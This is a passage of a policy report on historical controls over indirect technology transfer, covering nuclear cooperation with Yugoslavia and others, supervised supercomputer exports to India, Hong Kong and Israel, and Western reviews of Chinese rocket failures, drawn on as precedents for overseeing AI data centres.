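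Aid from the IAEA offers a partial check, because no single supplier government decides who receives it, so suppliers' choices are less likely to skew the results. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the agency's technical cooperation programme, which provides training, expert advice and equipment to member states. They linked weapons programmes to aid on the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making reactor fuel and handling it after use. One would expect any danger to come roughly from there, rather than from the programme's work on subjects such as medicine and farming. But recipients propose the projects themselves, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has an obvious reason to ask for help with fuel. It may therefore be harder with IAEA data than with data on suppliers' aid to tell whether aid encouraged a weapons programme or a government sought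 the aid because it already wanted weapons.

Together, the statistics give reasonable grounds for worrying more about help with enrichment, reprocessing and fuel than about help with running a power station. They are much weaker evidence on whether any particular training course sped up a weapons programme. To find that out, researchers would have to trace what the people who took the course did afterwards.

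### Yugoslavia's scientists

Hymans followed the people involved in Yugoslavia's nuclear programme under its communist leader, Tito, and found that civil aid had weakened the country's weapons effort. He objects to what he calls the "give-get" model, in which the recipient gets whatever the supplier gives. Suppliers may withhold practical experience, or the recipient may be too disorganised to absorb it. Cooperation can also draw talent out of the recipient country, because training physicists shows foreign laboratories which ones are worth hiring.

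His theory borrows the terms loyalty, voice and exit from the economist Albert Hirschman. A scientist with an international reputation has more to lose by staying loyal, because secret weapons work can't be published and many colleagues consider it dishonourable. Friends abroad make it safer to object (voice) and easier to leave (exit). If enough good scientists object or leave, the programme stalls, however much equipment it has.

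Yugoslavia looks like a difficult case for this theory, because it received so much nuclear aid. The Soviet Union agreed in 1956 to supply, without conditions, a 6.5-megawatt research reactor and ownership of its fuel. It also helped to build a small training reactor. The United States offered another research reactor in 1960 and $150,000 worth of equipment for a laboratory to extract plutonium on an experimental scale. Norwegian engineers began teaching Yugoslavs to reprocess fuel in 1962. By 1966 staff at Vinča, the main nuclear institute, had separated their first small quantities of plutonium.

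The help did transfer skills, but many of the people who had them left. Of the seven men who led Yugoslavia's three nuclear institutes during the programme's first decade, six had resigned by 1961, and four of those six had also left the country. The seventh resigned and left the country in 1964. One of the six, Anton Peterlin, used his foreign contacts to find posts in Germany and the United States. His replacement in Ljubljana, who had no scientific training, tried to keep the physicist Bogdan Povh in Yugoslavia by refusing to let him attend conferences abroad. Povh left for Germany on a tourist visa and later directed the Max Planck Institute for Nuclear Physics.

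Ivan Supek, the founding director of the institute in Zagreb, stayed and objected. He steered his staff towards theoretical physics to keep them out of weapons work, and he opposed importing the Soviet reactors. He lost his post as director in 1958, but his friends in European physics made him hard to silence, and he kept a seat on the national nuclear commission's scientific council until 1962.

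Dragoslav Popović's career is perhaps the best evidence for Hymans's argument. Popović spent two years in Norway and published data on the fission of uranium-235 that the nuclear powers had kept secret. Other histories cite him as an example of how naïve civil cooperation was. He turned down a permanent job in Norway and went home, so he was the kind of returning expert that critics worry about. But in 1961 he became the IAEA's director of safeguards, and he helped persuade Yugoslavia to accept inspections.

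Yugoslavia halved its nuclear programme's funding in 1966. Two years later, French visitors reported that a fifth of Vinča's scientific staff were working abroad. When Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, shortly after India's test, the country no longer had a programme capable of building one. The physicist Ivo Slaus attended the meeting where Tito gave the order and left for a research post in Washington less than a month later. The project officially continued until 1987 but made almost no progress.

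Hymans blames Yugoslavia's failure to build a bomb first on bad management, and argues that international ties turned the programme's decline into a collapse. The two causes are hard to separate. The government also cut the budget and, from about 1965, let people emigrate more freely, so some scientists would have left anyway. Most of the 440 who trained abroad in the 1950s came home, although Hymans thinks many of those who returned were the weaker ones.

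He also limits the theory to developing countries, especially those with badly run programmes, and exempts large countries such as India and China, which have enough scientists to withstand losing some. In a footnote, he mentions a striking counterexample, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked in the Netherlands and then took nuclear secrets home with him.

Hymans's account could explain why Bleek found a negative link and Miller found no clear one, since help might strengthen some programmes and undermine others. It doesn't refute Fuhrmann's finding, which is an average across many countries. If Hymans is right, that average hides a difference between well-run and badly run programmes, but a dataset with only 15 starts is far too small to test this.

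Hymans's mechanism also depends on weapons work being secret and disreputable. An engineer who moves from an inspected data centre to an uninspected one in the same country may be doing ordinary work there, without having to give up a career or a reputation. An AI supplier can therefore take less reassurance from his argument than Norway might have, except where foreign employers hire the best engineers away.

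### What American law says about nuclear help

The United States has separate rules for nuclear assistance. The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone under US jurisdiction to take part, "directly or indirectly", in producing special nuclear material (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) abroad without authorisation. The Department of Energy applies this through a rule, 10 CFR Part 810. Because power reactors make plutonium, the rule covers ordinary help with civil power stations as well as work closer to weapons.

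Part 810 covers training and consulting as well as technology. AECL's advice to the engineers at Rajasthan would have fallen outside the suppliers' 1978 guidelines, but Part 810 would cover an American company giving similar advice today. It also applies inside the United States if a company shares controlled technology with a foreign employee.

There are two kinds of permission:

- **General authorisation** covers most civil reactor work for countries on an approved list. The company needs no individual licence, but it must report to the department within 30 days of starting. The report identifies the customer and describes the work and where it takes place.
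- **Specific authorisation** covers countries that aren't on the list. It also covers the most sensitive subjects, including enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water production, in *any*, country. The company must apply and wait. The Secretary of Energy needs the State Department's agreement and consults other agencies. Once the department grants permission, the company must report when the work begins and when it ends.

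Public information, the results of fundamental research, and uranium mining and milling are exempt. The rule also mostly leaves out the conventional part of a power station, such as the turbines, which at Rajasthan was roughly the half that India designed itself. Companies can respond to a radiation emergency at an inspected site under a general authorisation, so a customer does not have to wait months for safety help.

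When considering a specific authorisation, officials must ask how significant the help would be compared with what the country can already do, and whether the country could get similar help elsewhere. These are sensible questions for anyone worried about indirect transfer, but officials have to estimate the answers in advance, largely from what the applicant and the intelligence agencies tell them.

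The department can also require assurances of peaceful use and a promise not to pass the technology on. That promise is much easier to apply to drawings than to a person. If an engineer attends an authorised course and changes jobs three years later, the company's reports will record the course but probably not the new job. Part 810 controls who may teach and what they may teach, which is also part of the approach in US rules on support for AI training, but it does not make anyone responsible for tracking the students.

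### Screening the IAEA's own aid

The IAEA inspects nuclear programmes and also helps countries develop them. Its rules for technical cooperation, revised in 1979, require recipients to promise not to use the help for weapons or any other military purpose. Projects in sensitive areas such as enrichment and reprocessing can carry extra safeguards. Agency staff review proposals, and the board of member governments approves the cooperation programme.

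The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised this screening in a March 2009 report. Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the United States then listed as sponsors of terrorism, had received more than $55 million in technical cooperation between 1997 and 2007. IAEA officials told the auditors that they judged requests on technical merit and did not sort countries into good and bad. India, Israel and Pakistan, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, also received help.

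The GAO also criticised American officials. Specialists at the Department of Energy and the national laboratories reviewed proposals for risks, but they often had little more than a project's title. They flagged several dozen proposals, most of which the IAEA later approved. The State Department had kept too few records for the auditors to tell how it had responded to the warnings.

None of this shows that the money contributed to a weapon. Much of the IAEA's aid goes to work such as cancer treatment and pest control, and withholding it would do little to slow a weapons programme. The GAO's evidence is about how well the screening worked, and a title alone is not enough to judge what a visiting expert will teach.

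The IAEA can refuse help when its members insist. In November 2006 its board put off an Iranian request for help with the safety of a heavy-water reactor at Arak, which would have been well suited to making plutonium. The following year, after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, the IAEA froze or limited 22 of its 55 projects involving Iran. The Arak request posed a dilemma because an unsafe reactor endangers people nearby, but safety advice also helps the operator run it. Iran's nuclear work had by then been in dispute for years, so the board had far more reason to be suspicious than a reviewer of an ordinary proposal would.

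### From declared sites to whole countries

Iraq showed how much inspectors could miss by concentrating on what a country declared. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, but in practice inspectors checked the material and sites it told them about. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium. Some of that work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre they had been visiting regularly.

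American intelligence also misjudged how Iraq would pursue a weapon. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq. According to Miller, it judged that an Iraqi weapons capability by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq instead pursued enrichment, without any power programme.

In 1997 the IAEA approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors a much broader view of a country. A state that accepts it has to declare:

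- uranium mines, and every building on a nuclear site;
- factories that make certain nuclear equipment, and exports of such equipment;
- research and development related to the fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material;
- its plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

Inspectors can ask to visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also sample surfaces for particles of enriched uranium or plutonium, which may remain long after a country has moved the material itself. The agency compares all this with satellite images, trade records and scientific papers to check whether the evidence about the country as a whole is consistent.

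This can reveal know-how indirectly. If a country has declared no enrichment research but its scientists publish papers on centrifuge parts, inspectors have reason to ask questions. The requirement to declare research is especially useful because it can draw attention to a project before it has any uranium to count. An inspector who knows a foreign company trained staff at a power station can also look for those people's names on later papers.

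But the protocol does not make countries report who attended a training course, what a foreign engineer explained or where former employees now work. Its definition of research excludes basic and theoretical science. Designing a bomb on paper involves no nuclear material, and the protocol gives inspectors no general right to search for such work. Accepting the protocol is also voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

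Technical skill can matter long before there is any equipment to find. Miller cites work by Scott Kemp showing that a country with fairly modest technical ability could build its own gas centrifuges and run them with almost no outward sign. Most countries that developed their own centrifuges did so undetected.

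## Supercomputers sold under supervision in the 1980s and 1990s

In the 1980s and 1990s, the United States let some countries buy supercomputers only if someone supervised what ran on them. Scientists could use the same machine to forecast the weather, simulate the shock wave that sets off a nuclear warhead or model a missile in flight. These sales are the closest precedent for a monitored AI data centre, because supervisors had to check both where a general-purpose computer was and how people used it.

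### India's weather computer

India wanted an American supercomputer to predict the monsoon, but it had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and its main arms supplier was the Soviet Union. After a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, India had rejected proposals that Americans operate the machine and make surprise inspections, saying these would infringe its sovereignty. Observers believed the United States had dropped both demands, but the two governments kept the details secret.

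The newspaper also mentioned a risk that would have remained even if India kept every promise. The owner of a supercomputer could use it to help write software that made slower computers run faster, and safeguards on the American machine would not cover those computers.

India asked for Cray Research's X-MP/24, which had two processors, but the US government would approve only the single-processor X-MP/14. *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* (Los Angeles Times) reports that the two governments signed an agreement on the $20 million sale in October 1987. In an answer recorded by the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of India's parliament, a minister said the two models used identical processors. The smaller model therefore gave India less computing power, but Indian programmers could probably learn nearly as much from it. They mainly missed the chance to practise splitting a job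 between processors, which India's own supercomputers later depended on.

NCMRWF, India's centre for medium-range weather forecasting, dates the dedication of its Cray supercomputer to 25 March 1989. Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, write that it stayed under "direct US security" until 1994. They don't say what that involved, but an episode from 1992 suggests that somebody enforced the rules. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, cites a Times of India report that Indian aeronautical engineers asked to use the computer for urgent work on a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles and were refused.

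The story is second-hand, and Cray officials were citing it to show that their safeguards worked. But the Indian press had presented the refusal as American high-handedness, which makes the story more believable. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi had singled out the supercomputer and the Light Combat Aircraft as symbols of cooperation in a letter to President Reagan in October 1987, but five years later the aircraft's engineers apparently could not use the supercomputer.

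The refusal shows only that the supervisors could stop people who asked openly. They would have had more trouble stopping a forecaster with a valid account who quietly ran a calculation for a colleague.

### What a security plan could require

Around 2001, US export regulations listed 36 conditions that officials could attach to a supercomputer licence. The list shows what a strict security plan looked like, but it does not show which conditions applied in India.

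Under the strictest terms, a committee that included at least one of the vendor's employees approved every user's account. Security staff chosen by the customer or its government issued the passwords while the vendor's representatives watched. University customers also each had to set up a group of experts to review every request for computer time.

Users could write and test programs in a restricted "development" mode. Before they could run a program with the machine's full resources, the security staff and the vendor's representatives had to certify that it served an approved purpose. After that, nobody could change it without permission. The operating system recorded how each job ran, so that staff could build a statistical profile of the program and notice, for example, if something labelled as a weather forecast didn't behave like one.

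Security staff checked the usage logs daily and kept them for at least a year. The plan could also require monthly reports, yearly inspections at short notice, and quarterly audits by an independent consultant approved by both governments and paid by the customer.

Several conditions limited what the customer could learn from vendor support. The vendor did all the maintenance and kept the spare parts where only its representatives could reach them. Only these representatives could read or change the operating system's source code. The vendor could not send the customer any technology for developing or producing the computer. A customer could therefore have a working supercomputer for years without learning to repair one. But none of the 36 conditions clearly stopped the vendor's staff from showing users how to make an approved program run faster, which is the kind of help that matters most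 at an AI site.

The vendor's representatives knew the machine better than any visiting official, so they were well placed to notice misuse, but their employer hoped to sell the customer its next computer. US officials nevertheless left most of the checking to vendors. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that Commerce Department officials might once have reviewed computer logs but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring, and they considered the safeguards plans ultimately the exporter's responsibility.

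Later plans relied more on the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, sets out a shorter standard plan, dating from after April 2006, in *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. This plan extends log retention to two years and still allows inspections at short notice. However, the customer's own security staff supervise accounts and inspect programs, and the standard terms no longer require the vendor to be present or to do the maintenance.

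### Open networks and locked rooms

The Hong Kong Observatory bought a Cray SV1 for weather forecasting in about 1999. According to Tech Monitor, the US government insisted on round-the-clock closed-circuit cameras and allowed only a handful of officers with security clearance to use the machine, which stood behind a glazed wall. Chan Chik-cheung, a senior forecasting officer, was not among them and said he could see the machine but not touch it.

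In November 1994 the United States approved a much looser arrangement in Israel. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* lists nine American machines approved for Israeli universities. The largest Cray would serve a network linking the country's leading universities. A 1987 Pentagon-sponsored study had reported that several of them had connections to nuclear weapons or missile work. The Wisconsin Project campaigned against such sales, but it also reports the arguments in their favour.

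Cray's employees could enter the computer centre at any time, but they would not watch the machine constantly and could not disable it if someone misused it. An American official who opposed the sale said safeguards were "impossible with such wide access" and called the conditions a fig leaf.

The Department of Energy reached the opposite conclusion about the network. It voted for the large shared Cray and against the smaller machines, reasoning that scientists who wanted to design bombs would be less likely to be detected on a computer in their own building. Cray similarly argued that weapons designers would not want to expose secret data and software on an open network. These arguments are reasonable for a secret weapons project, but less so for a calculation that looks like ordinary research. The government also approved the smaller machines, including one for the Technion, a university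 it had refused a Cray in 1989.

The Bureau of Industry and Security later partly addressed the problem of shared machines. Its standard plan defines "computational access" as the ability to create, load or execute a program, so someone who only retrieves stored results doesn't have it. Under the bureau's guidance, each remote site whose users had full access might need its own signed addition to the security plan. This made somebody at each site responsible, but it didn't make suspicious programs easier to recognise.

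### Aircraft or missiles?

The Israeli universities had permission to design aircraft on the Cray. An airflow program divides the space around an object into small cells and calculates the pressure and speed of the air in each. The user supplies the object's shape, speed and altitude, and the same program can analyse an aircraft's wing or a missile's fins. The official who opposed the sale argued that experts would find it nearly impossible to tell aircraft work from missile work, at least with enough confidence to support a diplomatic protest.

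He was probably right about the middle of the range, where a fast combat aircraft and a cruise missile have similar shapes and speeds. An inspector who saw the inputs for a warhead re-entering the atmosphere at many times the speed of sound would have a much easier job, but someone first had to pick that calculation out of all the others. A Cray spokesman said the US government would know about any large calculation that looked suspicious and could ask Israel for a copy, but that safeguard would fail if the calculation looked normal.

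The Indian and Hong Kong machines were allowed only for weather forecasting, so a supervisor could refuse both aircraft design and missile design without having to tell them apart. This narrow rule also kept people with legitimate work, including some of the owner's own staff, from using an expensive computer. An AI site licensed for training language models in general would be more like the Israeli network, since a developer can train civilian and military models with much the same software.

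Ordinary inspections revealed little about how exported supercomputers were being used. Officials visited some of the machines to confirm that the computers were still where they should be. Scientists at the Department of Energy's laboratories told GAO that it was easy to hide what a computer was doing, and that the visiting officials had no computer-specific training. Experts could find out by examining data inside the machine, but this would be expensive and intrusive.

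### How a threshold change ended supervision

In October 1995 a panel from five federal agencies rejected the sale of a Cray computer to Israel's Ministry of Defense. It was meant for a secret military site, where Americans could not check how Israel used it. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reports that a Cray official likened the site to a "black hole". A few months later, the United States approved the same sale after changing its definition of a supercomputer, although the site was still closed to Americans.

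US export rules then rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which measured raw speed and not how well a computer would run a particular program. The ministry's machine was rated at 2,625 MTOPS. Once the definition changed, computers below 7,000 MTOPS no longer needed a security plan, so an inaccessible site was no longer an obstacle.

The new rules, which took effect in January 1996, treated civilian and military buyers differently. In countries such as China and Russia, civilian buyers could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while buyers with military or weapons connections still needed a licence for computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more. The Israeli ministry would therefore still have needed a licence, but the licence would not have required a security plan. The nine computers approved for the Israeli universities in 1994 were also all below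 7,000 MTOPS. Under the new rules, a similar university could have bought any of them without a licence unless the exporter judged the university to be a weapons concern.

The Commerce Department approved 395 supercomputer licences in the 1995 fiscal year and 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies sold 77 high-performance computers to China and 19 to India without individual licences.

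The government justified the change largely with a Stanford University study, which predicted that by 1997 computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be too widely available to control. GAO found that the study had no empirical evidence for this conclusion, and that the government had not assessed how countries of concern might use the machines. In June 1998 the Department of Energy reported that computers in the 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS range might now be more useful to India and Pakistan for nuclear weapons work, because both had gained data from nuclear tests that May. That entire range was below the new civilian threshold.

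Congress restored part of the oversight in a law that took effect in 1998. Exporters had to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the countries in question, and officials had ten days to object. GAO later reported that the government required licences for nine exports to buyers of concern who had previously received such computers without a licence. The earlier system had therefore allowed some sales that officials would have wanted to review, though this doesn't show that the buyers misused the computers.

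Keeping the old threshold would also have become impractical. According to Bureau of Industry and Security material from the time, single commercial chips were expected to be rated above 2,000 MTOPS by early 2000. Officials could raise the threshold and stop supervising machines that were still useful to a weapons programme, or keep it and supervise ordinary office computers. Fixing the length of supervision in each sale, as the nuclear suppliers did with their 20-year rule on copied plants, would have kept existing installations under supervision, but it would not have covered new buyers of computers that had become commonplace.

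In 2006, the Federal Register rule *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* replaced MTOPS with a different performance measure and removed the separate section on high-performance computers from the US export regulations. Bureau of Industry and Security rules still require a signed security plan with some licence applications, but not for computers that need no licence.

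### Did refusals lead India to build its own?

India had hoped to buy a second Cray, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Cray built the $10 million machine, but American officials argued for two years over the safeguards, and India withdrew in December 1992. By then India had built its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked as many as 256 small processors and sold for $350,000. Auerbach reports that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. A Cray executive complained that the US government had created a competitor. India could also use the Param in its nuclear programme without restrictions.

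Earlier American refusals explain why India built its own supercomputers better than the collapse of the Bangalore sale does. The collapse came too late to have caused it, because India's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing had been selling the Param since 1991. Martin and Raghuram write that the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre and a defence laboratory built their own supercomputers because the United States had barred Crays from nuclear and space research. India could still buy some American computer equipment. According to the Wisconsin Project, its sensitive nuclear organisations tried to buy more than $30 million worth between 1988 and 1992, and obtained licences for about half.

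The Param was also less of a substitute than its speed suggests. It used American microprocessors, and US officials believed it was rated at about 2,000 MTOPS but could not get access to test it. Buyers had to adapt their programs to it. In 1996 the Bhabha centre still wanted a Cray for high-speed work because its own parallel machines would need modification. Gary Milhollin, the Wisconsin Project's director, argued that the Param vindicated the policy, since a country's ability to make a pistol is no reason to sell it an assault rifle.

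Cheap microprocessors were making parallel computers easier to build everywhere, so India would probably have built some even without the refusals. The refusals gave India a reason to start sooner and to spend public money on building these computers. They also left it with machines that Americans could not supervise, though these were weaker than the ones it might have bought.

### Misuse and suspicion

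The clearest proven violation of the period was by an IBM subsidiary, which pleaded guilty in 1998 to breaking US export laws after 17 computers went to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. It paid an $8.5 million fine. The sale was illegal and the site was not supervised, so the case provides little evidence about whether a security plan would have worked.

There is no public proof that anyone misused the supervised machines in India, Hong Kong or Tel Aviv. The allegations about Israel concerned the universities' other work and what their scientists might do with a faster computer. GAO also asked whether countries of concern had secretly added processors to American machines to exceed the permitted speed, and the agencies provided no evidence that they had. But the government had stopped reading logs, and China refused American visits to exported computers until at least June 1998, so officials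 might well have missed any misuse.

In the best-documented transfer from a supervised supercomputer, Indian engineers openly adapted forecasting programs from the weather centre's Cray to run on three Indian-built supercomputers, including one at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre. They did this in about 1994, when American supervision was reportedly ending. An engineer who worked on the version for Param, one of the three machines, said that it gave inexact results and ran unreliably, though the head of the Param programme disagreed. There is no evidence that the forecasting programs helped anyone to design a weapon, but the engineers gained practice in moving large scientific programs onto their own machines.

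## American help after Chinese rocket failures

American officials tried to control what foreign customers did with American supercomputers. They faced a different problem with satellites in the 1990s, when Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites kept failing. The satellite makers and their insurers wanted to know why, so American engineers helped review the failures. The best-known review followed the loss of the Intelsat 708 satellite in 1996. US officials who later studied that review worried more about what Chinese engineers could learn by watching the Americans look for the fault than about what the Americans had said about the rocket.

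### Cheap launches and narrow licences

The Reagan administration decided in September 1988 to let China launch American-built satellites. The main attraction was price. Intelsat, an international satellite cooperative, hired the state-owned China Great Wall Industry Corporation in 1992 partly because it charged much less than its European rival, Ariane. After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, US sanctions blocked such launches unless the president granted a waiver. Kan (2003), in *China*, a study for the US Congress, counts 13 waivers covering 20 satellite projects.

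Officials wanted safeguards because China's Long March rockets were developed from its missiles. The CSS-4, an intercontinental missile, also serves as the booster for several Long March models. Kan reproduces a CIA comparison of 11 kinds of technology and equipment. Six are the same in a satellite rocket and a long-range missile, four (including guidance) are similar, and only the warhead is unique to the missile.

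US licences therefore allowed little more than the help a launch required. A satellite maker has to tell the rocket's engineers how heavy the satellite is, how it attaches and how it vibrates. Companies shared such "form, fit, and function" data under *technical assistance agreements*, contracts with a foreign partner that the US government must approve in advance. The data licence for Intelsat 708 barred any assistance that might improve Chinese rockets. In January and February 1996, the satellite's maker, Space Systems/Loral, also reviewed the licences for two later launches. Those licences explicitly excluded any discussion of rocket failures.

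### The Intelsat 708 review

On 15 February 1996 the first Long March 3B tipped over before clearing its launch tower at Xichang and hit a hillside 22 seconds after lift-off. China reported six deaths. Lamb (2005), in *Satellites, Security, and Scandal*, puts the number of villagers killed or injured at more than a hundred.

Chinese investigators soon traced the fault to the inertial measurement unit, which tracks the rocket's orientation. In this unit, gyroscopes hold a small platform steady inside a set of pivoting frames, and motors turn the frames as the rocket moves around them. The investigators believed a wire to the inner frame's motor had broken. The flight data showed the rocket veering three times, in cycles of just over seven seconds, and the investigators thought the loose wire had reconnected at the end of each cycle.

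The insurers had paid out almost $500 million on earlier Chinese failures, and another American-built satellite, Apstar-1A, was due to fly on a Long March that summer. In March the insurers told China that they would cover the launch only after a final report on the crash and an independent review of it. China asked Wah Lim, a senior vice president at Loral, to chair the review. He recruited engineers from Loral, the American satellite maker Hughes and Daimler-Benz Aerospace, along with retired specialists from other organisations.

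Loral had several chances to notice that it needed a licence. On 11 April Stephen Bryen, an outside member of Loral's security committee, advised the company to show any report to the State Department before sending it to China. Everyone at the meeting agreed, but nobody took on the task. On 22 April a Loral export-control manager told the reviewers that they had no licence but could ask questions, accept or reject China's conclusions and discuss public information.

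State Department officials later said that he was wrong about public information. Giving a foreigner an encyclopaedia article requires no licence, but an experienced engineer who hands over the same article during a technical discussion may be performing a "defense service", which requires one. The law covers the expert's choice of what to point out, even if every fact is already in print.

The reviewers met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto in late April and in Beijing on 30 April and 1 May, with no US government monitor present. Kan reports that four Chinese representatives attended the first meeting and 22 the second, and that the reviewers also interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technicians. One evening in Beijing, the reviewers discussed the case among themselves at their hotel. A witness told Congress that China had almost certainly recorded the conversation.

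The reviewers doubted the explanation of the broken wire. Chinese simulations had reproduced only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight. Another part of the unit, the follow-up frame, should have swung back and forth as the rocket veered, but its readings stayed flat. The Chinese engineers dismissed those readings as bad data, but the reviewers wanted them explained. They also thought a single break that never reconnected would explain the flight more simply, and that the break might be outside the inner frame.

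Their report of about 200 pages recommended that China calculate the behaviour of the whole flight and then test it in a simulation using real guidance hardware. It also recommended stricter quality control, tougher environmental tests and backups for critical parts.

A Loral engineer, Nick Yen, faxed a draft of the report to China on 7 May and the final version, without attachments, on 10 May. No US official had reviewed either, though Loral later said that Yen had first removed the sensitive material. On about 14 May Robert Kovac, an export analyst at the Defense Department, read in the trade paper *Space News* that China had the report, and he telephoned Loral to ask about its licence. The next day Loral's export-control manager told him that China had not received the report. The manager learned only on 20 May that it had. The government then ordered the companies to stop, which ended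 plans for a third round of meetings in June.

By then Chinese engineers were testing the follow-up frame. In September China Great Wall dropped the broken-wire explanation and announced that the follow-up frame's circuit had failed. Joints between gold and aluminium had deteriorated inside the amplifier that powered the frame's motor.

### Why a method travels further than a part

US agencies disagreed about how much the review had helped China. In June 1996 the CIA reported that the review had revealed no significant missile know-how. In May 1997 the Defense Department's export-control office concluded that the review would probably make both rockets and missiles more reliable.

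In 1998 an interagency team tried to reconcile these assessments. It found that the report might have helped China find the true cause sooner, and that the advice could strengthen Chinese design and testing and make the country's rockets more reliable. Its greatest technical concern was that Chinese engineers had seen Western diagnostic methods, which could make all of China's rockets and missiles more reliable.

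The team also thought China was unlikely to use the Long March 3B's guidance unit in a future intercontinental missile. If the team was right, repairing the unit would do little for the missile programme, and the method would be almost the only reason for concern about missiles.

A better amplifier joint helps only rockets that contain that amplifier. The reviewers' way of working applies much more widely:

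- List every fault that could have produced the crash.
- Work out what each sensor should have recorded if that fault had occurred, for the whole flight and not just its first few seconds.
- Treat a reading that doesn't fit as a clue, unless there is proof that the sensor failed.
- Devise a test that separates the explanations still standing.

An engineer could follow the same steps to investigate problems unrelated to gyroscopes, such as a missile motor that shut down early or a slow AI training run. Chang Yang, vice-director of a Beijing institute that designed guidance systems, attended both rounds of meetings and could have passed on what he heard to missile engineers, though there is no public evidence that he did.

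However, these steps are ordinary engineering practice, and the Chinese investigators already used some of them. They showed the reviewers their own diagram of possible faults. The Americans and Europeans mainly added experienced judgement about whether an investigation was finished. Such tacit skill is hard to pass on in joint meetings that lasted only about four days.

### Hughes and Lockheed Martin

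Hughes had reviewed Chinese failures before. On 26 January 1995 a Long March 2E exploded while carrying Hughes's Apstar-2 satellite. Hughes blamed the fairing, the nose cone that protects the satellite, while China blamed vibration between the satellite and the rocket. A single licensing officer at the Commerce Department cleared Hughes's report for release to China without consulting the State or Defense departments.

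Commerce officials told Congress that Hughes had done its analysis without Chinese participation, but in December 1998 the Defense Department found that Hughes had worked closely with Chinese engineers for about six months. It said Hughes had exposed serious flaws in how the engineers calculated air pressure on the fairing, and had shown them how to improve "coupled loads analysis", which predicts the forces a rocket and its satellite exert on each other as they shake. Hughes denied that it had advanced China's missiles.

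China answered in *Clumsy Distortion of the Facts*, part of its 1999 rebuttal of the American allegations. It said that Chinese publications had explained the modelling method since 1980, and that later rockets flew with the same type of fairing and no reinforcement. If the second claim is true, China did not act on Hughes's main diagnosis. The first claim is a weaker defence, because the Defense Department's complaint was that Hughes had corrected oversimplified models, and engineers can misapply a published method.

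A case involving Lockheed Martin shows that government review can come too late. In 1994 a company that later became part of Lockheed assessed a Chinese motor for the Asiasat-2 satellite in a 50-page report. The Defense Department blacked out all but five pages, but according to the State Department, the company had already sent ten unedited copies to the satellite's owner, a Hong Kong company partly owned by the Chinese state. Lockheed denied breaking the law but agreed to a $13 million settlement in 2000.

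### Did the reviewers find the fault?

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Republican Christopher Cox to investigate. Its declassified report of May 1999, known as the Cox Report, concluded that Loral and Hughes had broken export law and improved the reliability of Chinese rockets, and that the information would also be useful for future missiles. The American and Chinese accounts of Intelsat 708 differ mainly over what China was doing in April and May 1996.

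| 1996 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | China lists four possible causes, including the follow-up frame | The same |
| April | China rules out the follow-up frame and concentrates on the inner frame | China decides on 9 April to simulate a fault in the follow-up frame, and starts writing the test guide on 16 April |
| 30 April to 1 May | China shows the reviewers a diagram that rules out everything except the inner frame | China shares only results that tests have confirmed |
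| May | China begins testing the follow-up frame about 20 May, after receiving the report | A simulation in mid-May points to the follow-up frame |
| June to July | Testing of the frame ends about 20 June | Tests from 17 June to 6 July trace the fault to the joints |

Both sides agree that China had considered the follow-up frame before the reviewers met, so the reviewers did not introduce the idea, though they may have revived it.

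China's version has some practical support. It says that Chinese engineers needed a month to build a platform support, circuits and cables for the simulation. If so, they could hardly have started from nothing when the report arrived and begun testing about ten days later. But the reviewers had raised the flat readings in Beijing nearly three weeks before the tests. China also published its version three years afterwards, without the planning papers it mentioned. That version implies that Chinese engineers told insurers and reviewers that only the inner frame was left while they were preparing to test something else. They may have done so to protect their secrets or reassure the insurers.

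The interagency team said that China "may" have found the cause sooner because of the review, which fits this record better than the claim that the reviewers solved the problem. Chinese engineers would probably have returned to the follow-up frame eventually, since the broken wire never explained the whole flight, but they might have launched another rocket first. The Defense Department thought the review could have prevented a further failure, which would have helped China far more than saving a few weeks.

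In April 1997 China announced 44 corrective actions, which together addressed all of the reviewers' recommendations. Only two of the 44 clearly matched actions on a much shorter list from a year earlier. Loral denied that any of the improvements came from its work. Some overlap with the recommendations was likely even without the reviewers' help, because almost any response to a crash includes better quality control, and China had investigated for months after the reviewers stopped.

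China's later launch record also suggests that something improved. Kan reports 27 consecutive successes from October 1996 to the end of 2002. By China's own count, Long March rockets had failed 6 times in 57 launches up to May 1999. At that failure rate, the chance of 27 successes in a row would be (51/57)²⁷, or about 5%. The true figure is probably lower, because the 57 launches include some of the good run. Starting the count just after a bad period makes any run look more remarkable, but something probably improved even so.

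China's launch record can't establish what effect the American help had. The record combines several types of rocket, and China had ample reason to tighten its own procedures after three satellites were destroyed in four years. One model, the Long March 2C, had already flown 14 times in a row without failing before Hughes's 1995 review began. Good diagnostic methods don't guarantee success either, since America's Titan 4 failed three times in a row in 1998 and 1999.

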